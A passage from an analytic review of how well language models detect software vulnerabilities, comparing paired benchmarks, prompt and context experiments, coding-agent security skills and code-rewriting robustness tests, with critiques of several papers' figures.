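$$\delta = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} - \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

Each of the two terms is an average over the open question and the question that names a class. For the samples from before 2025, the figures for two of the models are:

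| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code flagged, open question | 96.1% | 5.7% |
| Vulnerable code flagged, class named | 98.7% | 8.0% |
| **Average on vulnerable code** | 97.4% | 6.85% |
| Patched code cleared, open question | 4.5% | 93.6% |
| Patched code cleared, class named | 0.7% | 91.1% |
| **Average on patched code** | 2.6% | 92.35% |
| **Index (difference of the averages)** | +94.8 | −85.5 |

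A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged almost all of these samples as vulnerable, while GPT-4.1-mini cleared almost all of them. Their accuracies were 50.0% and 49.6%, respectively.

Such different models can have the same accuracy because accuracy and the index measure separate things. Write $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate. If a model always answers, it clears $1 - F$ of the patched samples, which gives

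$$\delta = D - (1 - F) = D + F - 1 \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D - F}{2}$$

The index depends on the sum of the rates at which a model flags vulnerable and patched samples, which reflects how often it says "vulnerable" overall, while accuracy depends on the difference between those rates. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 97.4% of both the vulnerable and the patched samples, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them.

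A model can have an index near zero because opposite biases on different prompts average out. Mistral's index of +11.9, one of the closest to zero in the study, is an average over two prompts. With the open question, it flagged 88.2% of vulnerable samples and cleared 10.5% of patched ones, for an index of +77.7. When the question named a class, it flagged 20.1% and cleared 73.9%, for an index of −53.8.

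The benchmark also measures how often a model ranks the exact CWE class of a vulnerable sample first, but the paper's abstract and body give different figures. The abstract gives a rate below 1.3%, while the best result in the body for the 2025 samples is 14.71%, from GPT-4.1-mini. The lower figure may refer to the older samples, which cover 74 classes compared with 19 in the 2025 samples, but the paper does not explain the difference. Even 14.71% is low, because a program that always answered "use after free" would score roughly twice as high on the 2025 samples. Judging by the paper's counts, that class appears to make up about a third of them.

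### Old and new samples, and overlap with training data

Zibaeirad and Vieira split the benchmark into 628 samples from before 2025 and 206 from 2025. The eight models averaged 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones. Their scores should have fallen on the newer samples if they had been relying on memories of published cases. The biases also persisted, at +90.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and −89.3 for GPT-4.1-mini.

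This is limited evidence about memorisation, because a model that scores 50% on old cases has no advantage to lose on new ones. The comparison rules out memory as the cause of a good score only because there was no good score. It can't show how a model that did well on the old samples would do on new ones. The split is also imperfect for Qwen3-4B, whose training cutoff the researchers could only estimate as late 2024 or early 2025.

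Fine-tuning three models on five public vulnerability datasets produced 15 variants, none of which scored above 50.4%. Qwen3-4B improved the most. Before fine-tuning, it answered only 37% of the older samples and scored 11.9%. Afterwards, it answered most of them and scored between 40% and 50%.

Fine-tuning did change the models' biases. On the older samples, Llama 3.1 had an index of −41 before fine-tuning, −92 after training on PrimeVul and +86 after training on the VDISC dataset, while its overall accuracy stayed between 48% and 51%. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that a model's original bias dominates fine-tuning, but these numbers better fit the view that training data can shift the bias strongly in either direction without improving detection. All five fine-tuned variants of DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards "safe", the opposite of the untuned model, but the comparison is not clean because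 the variants started from a version with 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest training on the contrast between vulnerable and patched versions instead, but have not yet tried it.

The fine-tuning runs also allowed a direct check for contamination, because about 60% of the CVE records from before 2025 appear in at least one of the five datasets. Models did not consistently improve more on the overlapping records. For example, Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the LineVul dataset improved by 33.2 points on CVE records that appeared in its training data and by 36.0 points on the others.

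Samples that shared a CVE number with a training record often contained different code. The training datasets label whole commits, so a record might include a different function from the one in CWE-Trace. In the eight LineVul cases that the researchers checked, the training split contained only safe functions, and the vulnerable one was in the held-out split. They estimate that about 84% of the 281 overlapping samples carried no usable information, but their own counts support at most 49%. They list 88 samples with a wrong CWE class and 49 from LineVul, which total 137 if no sample is in both groups.

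This null result concerns the data used for fine-tuning. It doesn't show what the models retained from pretraining, which probably included the kernel's code and its repair commits in full. Other studies of contamination have reached different conclusions.

All eight models tested in CWE-Trace were small or old by the time the results came out. Seven had between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the other was a smaller version of GPT-4.1 with a training cutoff of June 2024. The results therefore do not show how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

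### Pair results for stronger models

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models, some of them much stronger, on six sets of pairs. No model got more than about 25% of the pairs right on any set. Four of the seven did as follows on the largest set, a sample of 1,000 pairs:

| | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
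| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |

The large models rarely got a pair backwards by calling the vulnerable version safe and the repaired version vulnerable. When Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different answers, it was right about nine times in ten, but it gave different answers for only a fifth of the pairs. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got more pairs right than Opus 4.8 but also got almost six times as many backwards. The share of correct pairs alone doesn't show this difference in errors.

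The F1 score ranks these models quite differently from the share of pairs they get right, and a high F1 on such a benchmark mainly identifies the models that label code vulnerable most often. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, yet got only 8–12% of pairs right on those five. Across all 42 combinations of model and set, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, where 1 would mean an identical order. Its rank correlation with the share of correct pairs was 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

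Wrong labels can't explain results this low. Even if 10% of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would get most pairs right. GPT-5.2 flagged 84% of the repaired functions. Some of these may contain a second flaw, which would make flagging them correct, but it seems unlikely that most were still vulnerable. The prompt may have lowered some models' scores by a few points, because it asked for the verdict on the first line, before any written analysis. Missing context could also explain the results, but testing this requires experiments on the prompt and the surrounding code.

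Letting a model reason first doesn't clearly help it tell vulnerable code from patched code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 187 PrimeVul pairs with its reasoning mode off and on, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step analysis in both cases. Turning the mode on raised the share of vulnerable versions flagged from 45% to 78%, and the share of patched versions flagged from about 27% to about 60% (calculated from the model's overall rates). Detections and false alarms therefore both rose by about 33 points. Liu and Gao ran the reasoning mode at low effort because at the default setting the model often used up its whole budget before reaching a verdict, so more reasoning might have given a different result.

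Commercial models show the same lean on C code outside pair benchmarks. In May 2026, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, compared six of them on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, about half of them vulnerable. The models were GPT-5.4, Codex 5.3, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On the C functions, four of the six had a detection rate of at least 0.95 with a precision of at most 0.58. If half of the C functions were vulnerable, the false alarm rate of those four was at least

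$$0.95 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.58} - 1\right) \approx 0.69$$

In other words, they flagged at least roughly seven in ten safe C functions.

The researchers work for SuperIntel, which builds security models, and they argue in the paper that the field needs specialised models. Their own model came first, with false alarms on 9.7% of safe functions across the three languages, against 15–46% for the six general models. They used another team's test set, but they chose the settings and ran GPT-5.4, which had the lowest accuracy, without reasoning. They tested only 150 functions, so the results for each language come from a few dozen samples. The finding about false alarms on C is more credible than the ranking, because Cichoń and Dmitruk found a similar tendency with different data.

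The six models' overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, far above anything in the pair benchmarks. Opus 4.7 scored 78%, while the newer Opus 4.8 averaged the equivalent of about 56% over the six sets of pairs. Differences in languages and functions may explain some of the gap, but the choice of safe code probably contributes too. Dahiya and colleagues do not describe their safe functions as repairs of the vulnerable ones, and a vulnerable function is usually easier to tell from an unrelated safe function than from its own repaired version.

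### Correct verdicts with the wrong cause

A model can flag the right version but identify the wrong line as the flaw. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A C function called `get_conn_text` copies an address with `strncpy`, which can read past the end of the source data. The model correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` call and described the `strncpy` call as "good practice". A developer who trusted this answer would rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the real flaw in place.

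One study tested ten models, including Llama 3.2 3B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on the vulnerable and patched code from 114 CVE records whose root causes people had verified. Each model judged all 228 samples twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that named the CWE class, and had to state a root cause along with its verdict. GPT-5 then compared the stated cause with the verified one. It accepted differences in wording but rejected answers that blamed the wrong variable or check, or gave only a generic explanation.

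Of the 4,560 verdicts, 2,394 (52.5%) were correct, again close to chance. GPT-5 judged the reasoning to be wrong in 725 of the correct verdicts (30.3%). That share was 34.6% with the plain prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the class. Grok 4, one of the strongest models in the test, gave a wrong cause for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts with the plain prompt.

Lu and colleagues checked a sample of the GPT-5 judge's decisions by hand and found that 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were wrong. If the same error rates hold for the correct verdicts, about 29% of those verdicts rest on wrong reasoning, so correcting for the judge's errors barely changes the estimate.

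The 2,394 correct verdicts include patched samples that a model rightly called safe, so the 30.3% is not the share of correctly flagged vulnerabilities with a wrong explanation. That share is far higher for some models. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but identified the actual cause in fewer than 10%, so its explanation was wrong for at least seven in eight of the vulnerabilities it flagged.

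Naming the vulnerability class helped most when the name indicated what to look for. The share of answers with wrong reasoning fell from 72.5% to 52% for null pointer flaws, but only from 66.7% to 65.8% for CWE-119, a broad class that covers many kinds of memory error.

Lu and colleagues also counted the pairs for which a model reasoned correctly about both versions. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did so for fewer than 30% of pairs. This is a share of all pairs, including those where the model misdiagnosed the vulnerable version, so it does not support the researchers' inference that a model which correctly identifies a vulnerability fails to understand its repair more than 70% of the time. For example, if a model explained half of the vulnerable versions correctly and got both versions right in 30% of pairs, it would have misunderstood the repair in 40% of the cases where it understood the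 flaw.

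## Experiments that vary the prompt and the surrounding code

The low scores on paired benchmarks could mean that models don't recognise the flaws, or that the prompts were badly written or left out code the models needed. To separate these explanations, researchers have varied the prompt's wording and hints, the surrounding code and the model, and checked which changes affect the answers.

### The wording of the question

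*Beyond prompting* (Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato, 2025) tested how much a prompt's exact wording matters. The researchers started with "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" and wrote nine versions with the same meaning, for example by using synonyms or turning the question into a command. They also inverted all ten ("Is the following code free from vulnerabilities?") and used each prompt with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, which made 40 prompts. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model answered every prompt ten times for each of 77 vulnerable Java methods and their repaired versions. Reading and labelling the 123,200 responses took 350 hours.

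Rewording changed the F1 score by up to 10 points. Scores ranged from 53% to 69% without step-by-step reasoning and from 35% to 72% with it. A program that always answers "vulnerable" would score 67% on these methods, only 5 points below the highest score. The direct prompts tended to make models answer "vulnerable", and much of the variation in F1 may reflect how often they did so. The reasoning prompts may also have encouraged that answer, because they ended with the unfinished sentence "Therefore, the number of vulnerabilities is". Inverting the question lowered GPT-3.5's scores but sometimes raised Llama 2's.

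*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) made larger changes to the prompt, comparing four zero-shot versions on VulnSage, a set of 593 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Xen, each with its repaired code. The baseline prompt asks for a yes or no and a CWE class, and forbids any explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt sets out six steps, from describing the code's structure to suggesting improvements. "Think" tells the model to write down possible attacks and rule out false alarms before giving its assessment. "Think & Verify" also asks for a confidence score. If the score is below 90%, the model must analyse the code again; otherwise, it checks its findings before giving a final verdict.

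On average, ten open models flagged 36.7% of the vulnerable samples with the baseline and 57.9% with Think & Verify, but individual models moved in opposite directions:

| Vulnerable samples flagged | Baseline | Chain of thought | Think | Think & Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 93.9% | 30.8% | 38.0% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 64.8% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 45.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 22.3% | 80.3% | 81.4% | 70.8% |
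| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% | 64.7% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.0% | 32.2% | 38.8% | 53.0% |

The paper also reports that average accuracy on patched code rose from 34.0% to 57.7%, but the 34.0% looks like a calculation error. With the baseline prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B flagged 0.3% of the vulnerable samples, yet its reported accuracy on the patched ones is only 49.9%. That would mean it flagged half of the patched code and almost none of the vulnerable code. For nine of the ten models, the reported accuracy on patched code is within three points of half the share of vulnerable samples that the model did not flag. This would happen if the models flagged both versions at similar rates and the correct answers on patched code were divided by the number of all samples instead of just the patched ones.

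Doubling the baseline figures for patched code gives the baseline an average accuracy of about 52% over both versions, against 58% for Think & Verify. The gain would then be about five points rather than the 22 implied by the published figures. Some of this gain may come from clearer answers, because the scoring counts unclear answers as wrong and Think & Verify produced fewer of them than the chain-of-thought prompt (9.1% against 20.3%).

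To check for memorisation, Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the test on ten samples from 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. With Think & Verify, average accuracy on the vulnerable versions was 67.5%, higher than on the older set. They concluded that the models rely on reasoning rather than memory. However, accuracy on the patched versions fell from 57.7% to 51.0%, so the models may just have flagged more code as vulnerable. Ten samples are also far too few for a reliable estimate, since a model that finds seven of ten vulnerabilities could have a true detection rate between about 35% and 93%.

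Naming the CWE class also has mixed effects. It reduced the share of wrong explanations in Lu and colleagues' study, but in CWE-Trace, Mistral went from flagging most samples to clearing most of them. *From Large to Mammoth* (Lin and Mohaisen, 2025) cites work by Khare and colleagues in which such hints clearly helped and GPT-4 scored highly on synthetic test programs. Synthetic programs usually contain one simple example of a weakness, so a model may need little more than the weakness's name to find it.

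### CORRECT: supplying the missing code

Li, Xu and colleagues challenged the low scores most directly in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (April 2025). They dispute three common beliefs: that models do no better than guessing, that they can't tell patched code from vulnerable code, and that larger models do no better than smaller ones. They attribute all three to tests that leave out context, and they built a test called CORRECT to show this.

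The main example is CVE-2017-7875, in a C function called `enl_ipc_get`, which joins pieces of a message in a growing block of memory. The function stores the message's length in a 16-bit number, which returns to zero after 65,535. A very long message therefore gets too little memory, and the program writes past the end of the block. The fix uses a larger number type.

GPT-4o received only the repaired function and flagged it as vulnerable. The reason given was that `erealloc`, the helper that allocates memory, might fail and return a null pointer. The standard C function `realloc` can do this, but this project's `erealloc` stops the whole program when it runs out of memory, so `enl_ipc_get` never receives a null pointer from it. This behaviour is visible only in the helper's code, which the prompt did not include.

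CORRECT contains 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from 364 projects, covering 99 CWE classes. Li and colleagues checked 50 pairs by hand and found 98% of the labels correct. Each pair comes with the functions that the code calls, up to two levels deep, and the relevant types, macros and global variables. This context averages 13,249 tokens, more than eight times the length of the function. The researchers tested 13 models, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, on 400 of the pairs.

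They also changed the scoring. A model gets credit for a vulnerable function only if its explanation includes the real cause, with GPT-4o as the judge. For a repaired function, only a claim that the original flaw is still there counts as a false alarm. If the model reports something else, in the strict version of the test they tell it to ignore that finding and look again, up to four times. In a manual check, the judge was right in 91 of 99 cases.

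When given only the function and scored in the usual way, most models had an accuracy of 50–55%. With context and strict scoring, DeepSeek-R1 reached an accuracy of 67%, and smaller models reached about 60%. R1 had a precision of nearly 80% and got 37% of pairs right. On a balanced test, R1's figures imply that it named the real flaw in about 45% of the vulnerable functions and still reported it in about 11% of the repaired ones.

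This comparison changes the context and the scoring at the same time, and the scoring alone could produce a gain of this size. Suppose a model flags every function, vulnerable or repaired. The usual scoring gives it an accuracy of 50%. If it names the real flaw in 45% of the vulnerable functions and claims that the flaw remains in 11% of the repaired ones, CORRECT's scoring gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.45 - 0.11}{2} = 67\%$$

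The new score is arguably fairer, because a repaired function may contain other flaws. But a developer using this model would still get a warning about every function. Li and colleagues also ran the models with context and the usual scoring, which would isolate the effect of context, but in their main argument they compare the function-only test with strict mode.

CORRECT's prompt also names the true CWE class, marks the lines connected to the vulnerability with the comment "potential", and includes an instruction to concentrate on them. Someone who already knew the flaw had to choose those lines. CORRECT therefore tests whether a model can confirm a suspected flaw, which is easier than finding one in unfamiliar code.

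The results are strongest as evidence that models do not simply ignore repairs. R1 named the original flaw about four times as often before the repair as after it. A model that flags code at random, at a fixed rate, can judge both versions correctly in at most 25% of pairs. Li and colleagues also read the explanations for 37 false alarms on repaired code. In each case, either R1 or DeepSeek-V3, a model without built-in reasoning, was wrong and the other was right. V3 overlooked the repair in 6 of its 16 errors and R1 in 2 of its 21. In the other cases the model recognised the repair but wrongly judged it insufficient. Six times, R1 first reached the right answer and then switched to the wrong one.

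The evidence against the first belief is weaker. The best model missed more than half of the flaws even when the prompt named the vulnerability class and marked the lines.

### When more code does not help

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested whether more context improves accuracy by giving models a function alone or with different amounts of related code. Only three of 12 comparisons between these settings showed a statistically significant difference, and all three favoured less context. GPT-4.1 Mini, the weakest model in the study, lost the most accuracy when it received more code. These results suggest that missing context is not the main cause of the models' errors.

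CWE-Trace also supplied the functions and definitions that a reader would need, and its eight models still scored about 50%. In VulnSage, samples that covered several files tended to be called "vulnerable" more often than single functions. With the baseline prompt, DeepSeek-V2 flagged 92.6% of the vulnerable single functions and 94.7% of the vulnerable multi-file samples, while its reported accuracy on patched code fell from 7.4% to 1.9%. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different vulnerabilities and only 27 of the 593 cases were single functions. Still, longer code contains more that a model could flag, whether or not the flaw is present.

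Another reason is that the added code may not include what the model needs. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a driver function that is dangerous only because other code may call it with a null pointer after an error, which leads to an invalid release of a lock. A model has to see the callers to find this flaw. CORRECT supplies the functions that the code calls but not the ones that call it, so its 13,000 tokens of context would not have helped here.

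Models seem to benefit more when they can choose what to read. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) summarises results from JitVul, a benchmark by Yildiz and colleagues. Agents, which are models that can take several steps and use tools, fetched callers and called functions as needed and got more pairs right than models given a plain prompt. The plain-prompt models often had higher F1 scores, but this is weak evidence against the agents because F1 on pairs mostly rewards answering "vulnerable" often.

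*DREA* (2026) describes a similar system for Python projects. A strong model proposes a possible flaw, and a smaller model searches for code that would confirm or refute it. The researchers attribute most of their improvement to this targeted search. That explanation is consistent with CORRECT's results, because people had already selected the relevant code there.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

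Lin and Mohaisen tested 21 models on whole files with a plain yes-or-no question. Most were open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The Java set had 140 vulnerable files and their repaired versions, and the C and C++ set had 100 vulnerable and 100 repaired files from Big-Vul.

Model size had no consistent effect on detection. On Java, Llama 2 had an F1 score of 51.6% with 7 billion parameters, 41.2% with 13 billion and 51.9% with 70 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 flagged under 3% of the vulnerable Java files, while the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 39%. Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, flagged 79%, about twice as many as GPT-4.

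Gemma's lead does not show that it detects vulnerabilities better. It gave a clear answer for 79% of the vulnerable files, and every clear answer was "vulnerable". Its precision implies 138 errors on the 140 repaired files, counting unclear answers as wrong. Most of these models seem to differ mainly in how readily they answer "vulnerable", and there is little reason to expect that tendency to improve with size.

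The apparent advantage of Java over C and C++ has a similar problem. The best F1 score was 58.0% on Java and 34.7% on C and C++, both from a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model's C and C++ figures imply that it was marked wrong on all 100 repaired files, so the test shows no ability to recognise safe code. The labels may be unreliable in both sets. Big-Vul has many wrong labels, and the Java file that Lin and Mohaisen print as an example of vulnerable code is a unit test, which a developer probably changed to match a repair elsewhere.

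They also found that models did better with a larger "context window", meaning a higher limit on input length, not more surrounding code. Gemma 7B flagged 38% of vulnerable Java files with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 78% with a limit of 8,192. The share of clear answers also rose, from 54% to 94%, so much of the gain probably came from letting the model read the whole file.

In CORRECT, the effect of model size depended on the context and scoring. With the function alone and the usual scoring, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 671-billion-parameter R1. When models had context and had to name the real flaw, larger ones did clearly better. Guessing the cause is much harder than guessing "vulnerable", which a small model can do as well as a large one. Even so, the advantage of size was clear in only four of the ten top-level CWE categories.

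More reasoning brought small gains in accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote about five times as much reasoning on its high setting as on its medium one, and its accuracy on CORRECT rose by less than five points. Li and colleagues also made a 14-billion-parameter model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it finished. Accuracy first rose by up to three points, then fell below its starting level because the model became too cautious about reporting flaws and missed more of them. In Liu and Gao's test, by contrast, turning on a DeepSeek model's reasoning mode made it flag far more code.

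### Written instructions for coding agents

Developers increasingly give coding agents "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. A security skill might tell the agent to list suspicious operations, trace where their data comes from and check each finding before reporting it. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest test of such instructions.

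One experiment tested 37 skills, selected from 12,402 public ones because they had different procedures and suited the Linux kernel. It used 100 kernel vulnerabilities with CVE records from June 2026, ten from each of ten CWE classes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran each skill on every vulnerability with four models, for 14,800 runs in total. The agent received the full source code from just before the fix and the names of the files that the fix changed. It had no access to the internet or the project's history.

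Only 11.1% of runs named the right function, statement and CWE class. The function was right in 24.4% of runs, and both function and statement were right in 18.3%. Of the runs that found the right statement, 39% named the wrong class. The class criterion is strict, since the ten classes include both "use after free" and "expired pointer dereference", which overlap heavily.

Runs with the best skill were fully correct 15.75% of the time, and runs with the worst 3%. Several of the better skills had the agent search broadly and then verify each candidate, while the weaker ones more often had it start from a narrow list of dangerous operations. The choice of model mattered about as much, with rates from 5.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 20.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The study has no runs without a skill, so it can't show whether the public skills helped.

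Xue and colleagues used a language model to assign one main cause to each unsuccessful run:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| **The agent** | |
| did not analyse relevant code that was available | 29.3% |
| did not connect the operations that are unsafe together | 11.7% |
| misunderstood a function, check or lock | 7.6% |
| reached a conclusion that the evidence did not support | 4.9% |
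| dropped a suspicion before settling the decisive question | 4.2% |
| lost or changed a finding when writing the report | 1.3% |
| carried out a planned step badly | 0.9% |
| **The instructions** | |
| did not ensure that the agent covered the related code | 15.8% |
| gave no method for reasoning about the kernel | 15.6% |
| did not adapt the review to the task | 3.8% |
| had other gaps, such as relying on missing tools | 5.0% |

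In one run where the agent failed to connect the operations, it identified that a request to a device could time out and that the program then released the buffer, but it didn't account for the hardware possibly still using it, so it missed a use-after-free. Human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the labels in a sample of 374, so the larger categories are informative but the differences between the small ones are not.

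The team then had a language model rewrite five of the best skills based on how those skills had failed on these 100 cases. The comparison was better this time because the same four models ran both the old and new instructions on 100 further vulnerabilities. The share of fully correct runs rose from 6.05% to 11.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 8.6% to 18.4%, but Haiku 4.5 only improved from 3.4% to 4.4%. A model therefore seems to need a certain level of ability to benefit from better instructions.

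The rewriting cut failures attributed to the instructions from about 163 runs to one. Total failures fell by only 103, from 1,879 to 1,776, because failures attributed to the agent rose by about 60. Many runs that no longer failed because of poor instructions evidently failed for another reason.

The five original skills did much worse on the new cases than on the first set, where four of them had been fully correct in at least 15% of runs. They averaged about 6% on the new cases, well below the 11.1% average for all 37 skills on the first set, so having picked the luckiest skills can't fully explain the drop. The new cases may have been harder. Memorisation may also have helped on the first set, at least for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the version tested came out in August 2026, two months after that set's CVE records. Its rate fell from 20.2% across all skills on the first set to 8% with the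 five original skills on the new cases, the largest relative drop of the four models.

### What transfer depends on

The type of flaw makes a large difference, and how common the type is does not seem to explain it. In the kernel study, use after free was the most frequent class among that month's CVE records, but agents were fully correct in only 11.6% of those runs, compared with 39.5% for out-of-bounds writes and 29.2% for out-of-bounds reads. The evidence for out-of-bounds flaws is often close together, such as an index and the size of the memory it points into. For locking errors, agents named the right statement in under 2% of runs, perhaps because finding one can require working out what several parts of the kernel are doing at the same moment.

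CORRECT shows a similar pattern. The best F1 scores were about 70% for calculation errors and for resource errors such as out-of-bounds reads, and about 60% for access control. Li and colleagues attribute their lowest scores to rare types of vulnerability. But one of their four "rare" categories, the mishandling of exceptional conditions, is more common in their source datasets (7.0% of records) than calculation errors (5.8%). The scores for the other three are based on 10 to 30 pairs each. A model has probably read about all of these weaknesses many times. Applying that knowledge to new code seems to depend more on whether it can gather and connect the evidence than on how rare the weakness is.

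Two other effects recur across models and datasets. Changing the prompt strongly affects how often a model answers "vulnerable", but usually has much less effect on how well it tells vulnerable code from repaired code. Extra code doesn't reliably help unless a person or an agent has chosen it to answer a particular question. Stronger models also did better in both CORRECT and the kernel study, which required models to identify the actual flaw, although memorisation may have inflated the best result in the kernel study.

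There is much less evidence for other effects. Only GPT-3.5 clearly did worse when asked whether code was free of vulnerabilities, and the finding that models do better on Java than on C and C++ comes from one comparison of two different datasets. Lin and Mohaisen found that adding two solved examples to the prompt lowered the F1 score of all four models they tested on Java, for instance from 58.0% to 44.6% for Gemma 7B. But the examples also took up part of the models' limited input, and newer models accept far longer prompts.

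Most of these experiments used vulnerabilities that were public before the models' training ended. They show what makes a known flaw easier or harder for a model to identify, but memory could have helped the model in any of them.

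## Experiments that rewrite code without changing what it does

Researchers can test whether a model is relying on familiar text by rewriting the code without changing what it does. Common changes are renaming variables, adding code that has no effect, and reordering statements that don't depend on each other. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that analysed the code should give the same answer before and after the changes.

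Software testers call this kind of experiment metamorphic testing, and *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews its use on models that process code. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 94 different rewrites in 28 publications. The most common was renaming variables, which appeared in 25 of the publications.

### What a changed verdict shows

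These two C functions do the same thing:

```
void greet(char *name) {        void f(char *a) {
    char buffer[16];                int unused = 0;
    strcpy(buffer, name);           char b[16];
    puts(buffer);                   strcpy(b, a);
}                                   puts(b);
                                }
```

Both functions, `greet` and `f`, copy text of any length into 16 bytes of memory. A name of 16 or more characters does not fit, because `strcpy` also copies a byte that marks the end of the text, so both functions are vulnerable. If a model calls `greet` vulnerable and `f` safe, something other than the program's behaviour affected its answer. The word `buffer`, which appears in many articles about overflows, may have influenced the answer. The difference may also be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Evaluators therefore also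 need to run the original several times.

A model that flags both the original and the rewritten function may still not have compared the input's length with the buffer's size. Both versions call `strcpy`, and a model that reacts to this call alone would flag both. It would also flag a third version that is safe because it first runs `if (strlen(name) >= sizeof buffer) return;`. A model that answers "vulnerable" to everything would give stable verdicts too. Stable verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a model detects vulnerabilities, unless it can also tell vulnerable code from repaired code.

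These rewrites also do not rule out memorisation, since a model might still recognise a published case by its structure when the variables have new names. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) applies such rewrites to a different kind of bug, and presents them as a test of robustness, not as a way to exclude memorisation.

### SecLLMHolmes

*Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, December 2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and CodeLlama. Its framework, SecLLMHolmes, has 17 prompts and 228 test programs: 48 short handwritten programs, 30 from real projects and 150 rewritten versions of the handwritten ones.

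Eighty-four of the rewrites made trivial changes, such as random names, extra spaces or code that never runs. The other 66 were misleading. For example, the researchers named an unsafe function "non_vulnerable", or added a library call that programmers associate with danger or safety but that did not affect the flaw.

The paper's main result is that changed names and added library calls led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for PaLM 2. These percentages seem to include cases where only the explanation went wrong. In the detailed results for the misleading rewrites, the verdict changed from right to wrong in 18 of 198 tests (9%) for GPT-4 and 37 (19%) for PaLM 2's chat model. Adding the cases where only the explanation went wrong gives about 17% and 26%.

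The name "non_vulnerable" reduced accuracy the most. With the plainest prompt, CodeLlama 34B and both versions of PaLM 2 each lost eight or nine correct verdicts out of 12, but GPT-4 lost none. GPT-4 was more sensitive to library calls. One program reserved four bytes for each character of its input, too few because it replaced every `&` with the five characters `&amp;`. When the researchers added a harmless call to `strcat`, GPT-4 answered "vulnerable" but identified that call as the flaw. When they instead used `strncat`, which limits how many characters are appended, GPT-4 answered that the program was safe.

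A model's verdicts can be stable even when it doesn't distinguish vulnerable code from repaired code. With the plainest prompt, CodeLlama kept all its correct verdicts after every trivial rewrite. But when Ullah and colleagues gave it two vulnerable programs and their repaired versions ten times each, it answered "vulnerable" every time.

Some of the losses may also be due to chance. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, GPT-4 gave conflicting answers to some repeated prompts. The tables count only verdicts that changed from right to wrong, not from wrong to right, so random changes would look like errors caused by rewriting the code.

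### Tests on newer models

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test on ten models, all but GPT-3.5 newer than those in SecLLMHolmes, using 100 small programs from Juliet, a public suite of synthetic test cases. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied 26 kinds of rewrite while leaving the faulty lines untouched. Their score, a reasoning F1, counts a vulnerability as found only if the model also identifies its cause:

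| Reasoning F1 | Plain prompt, original | Plain prompt, rewritten | Class named, original | Class named, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 53.5% | 26.8% | 62.0% | 47.5% |

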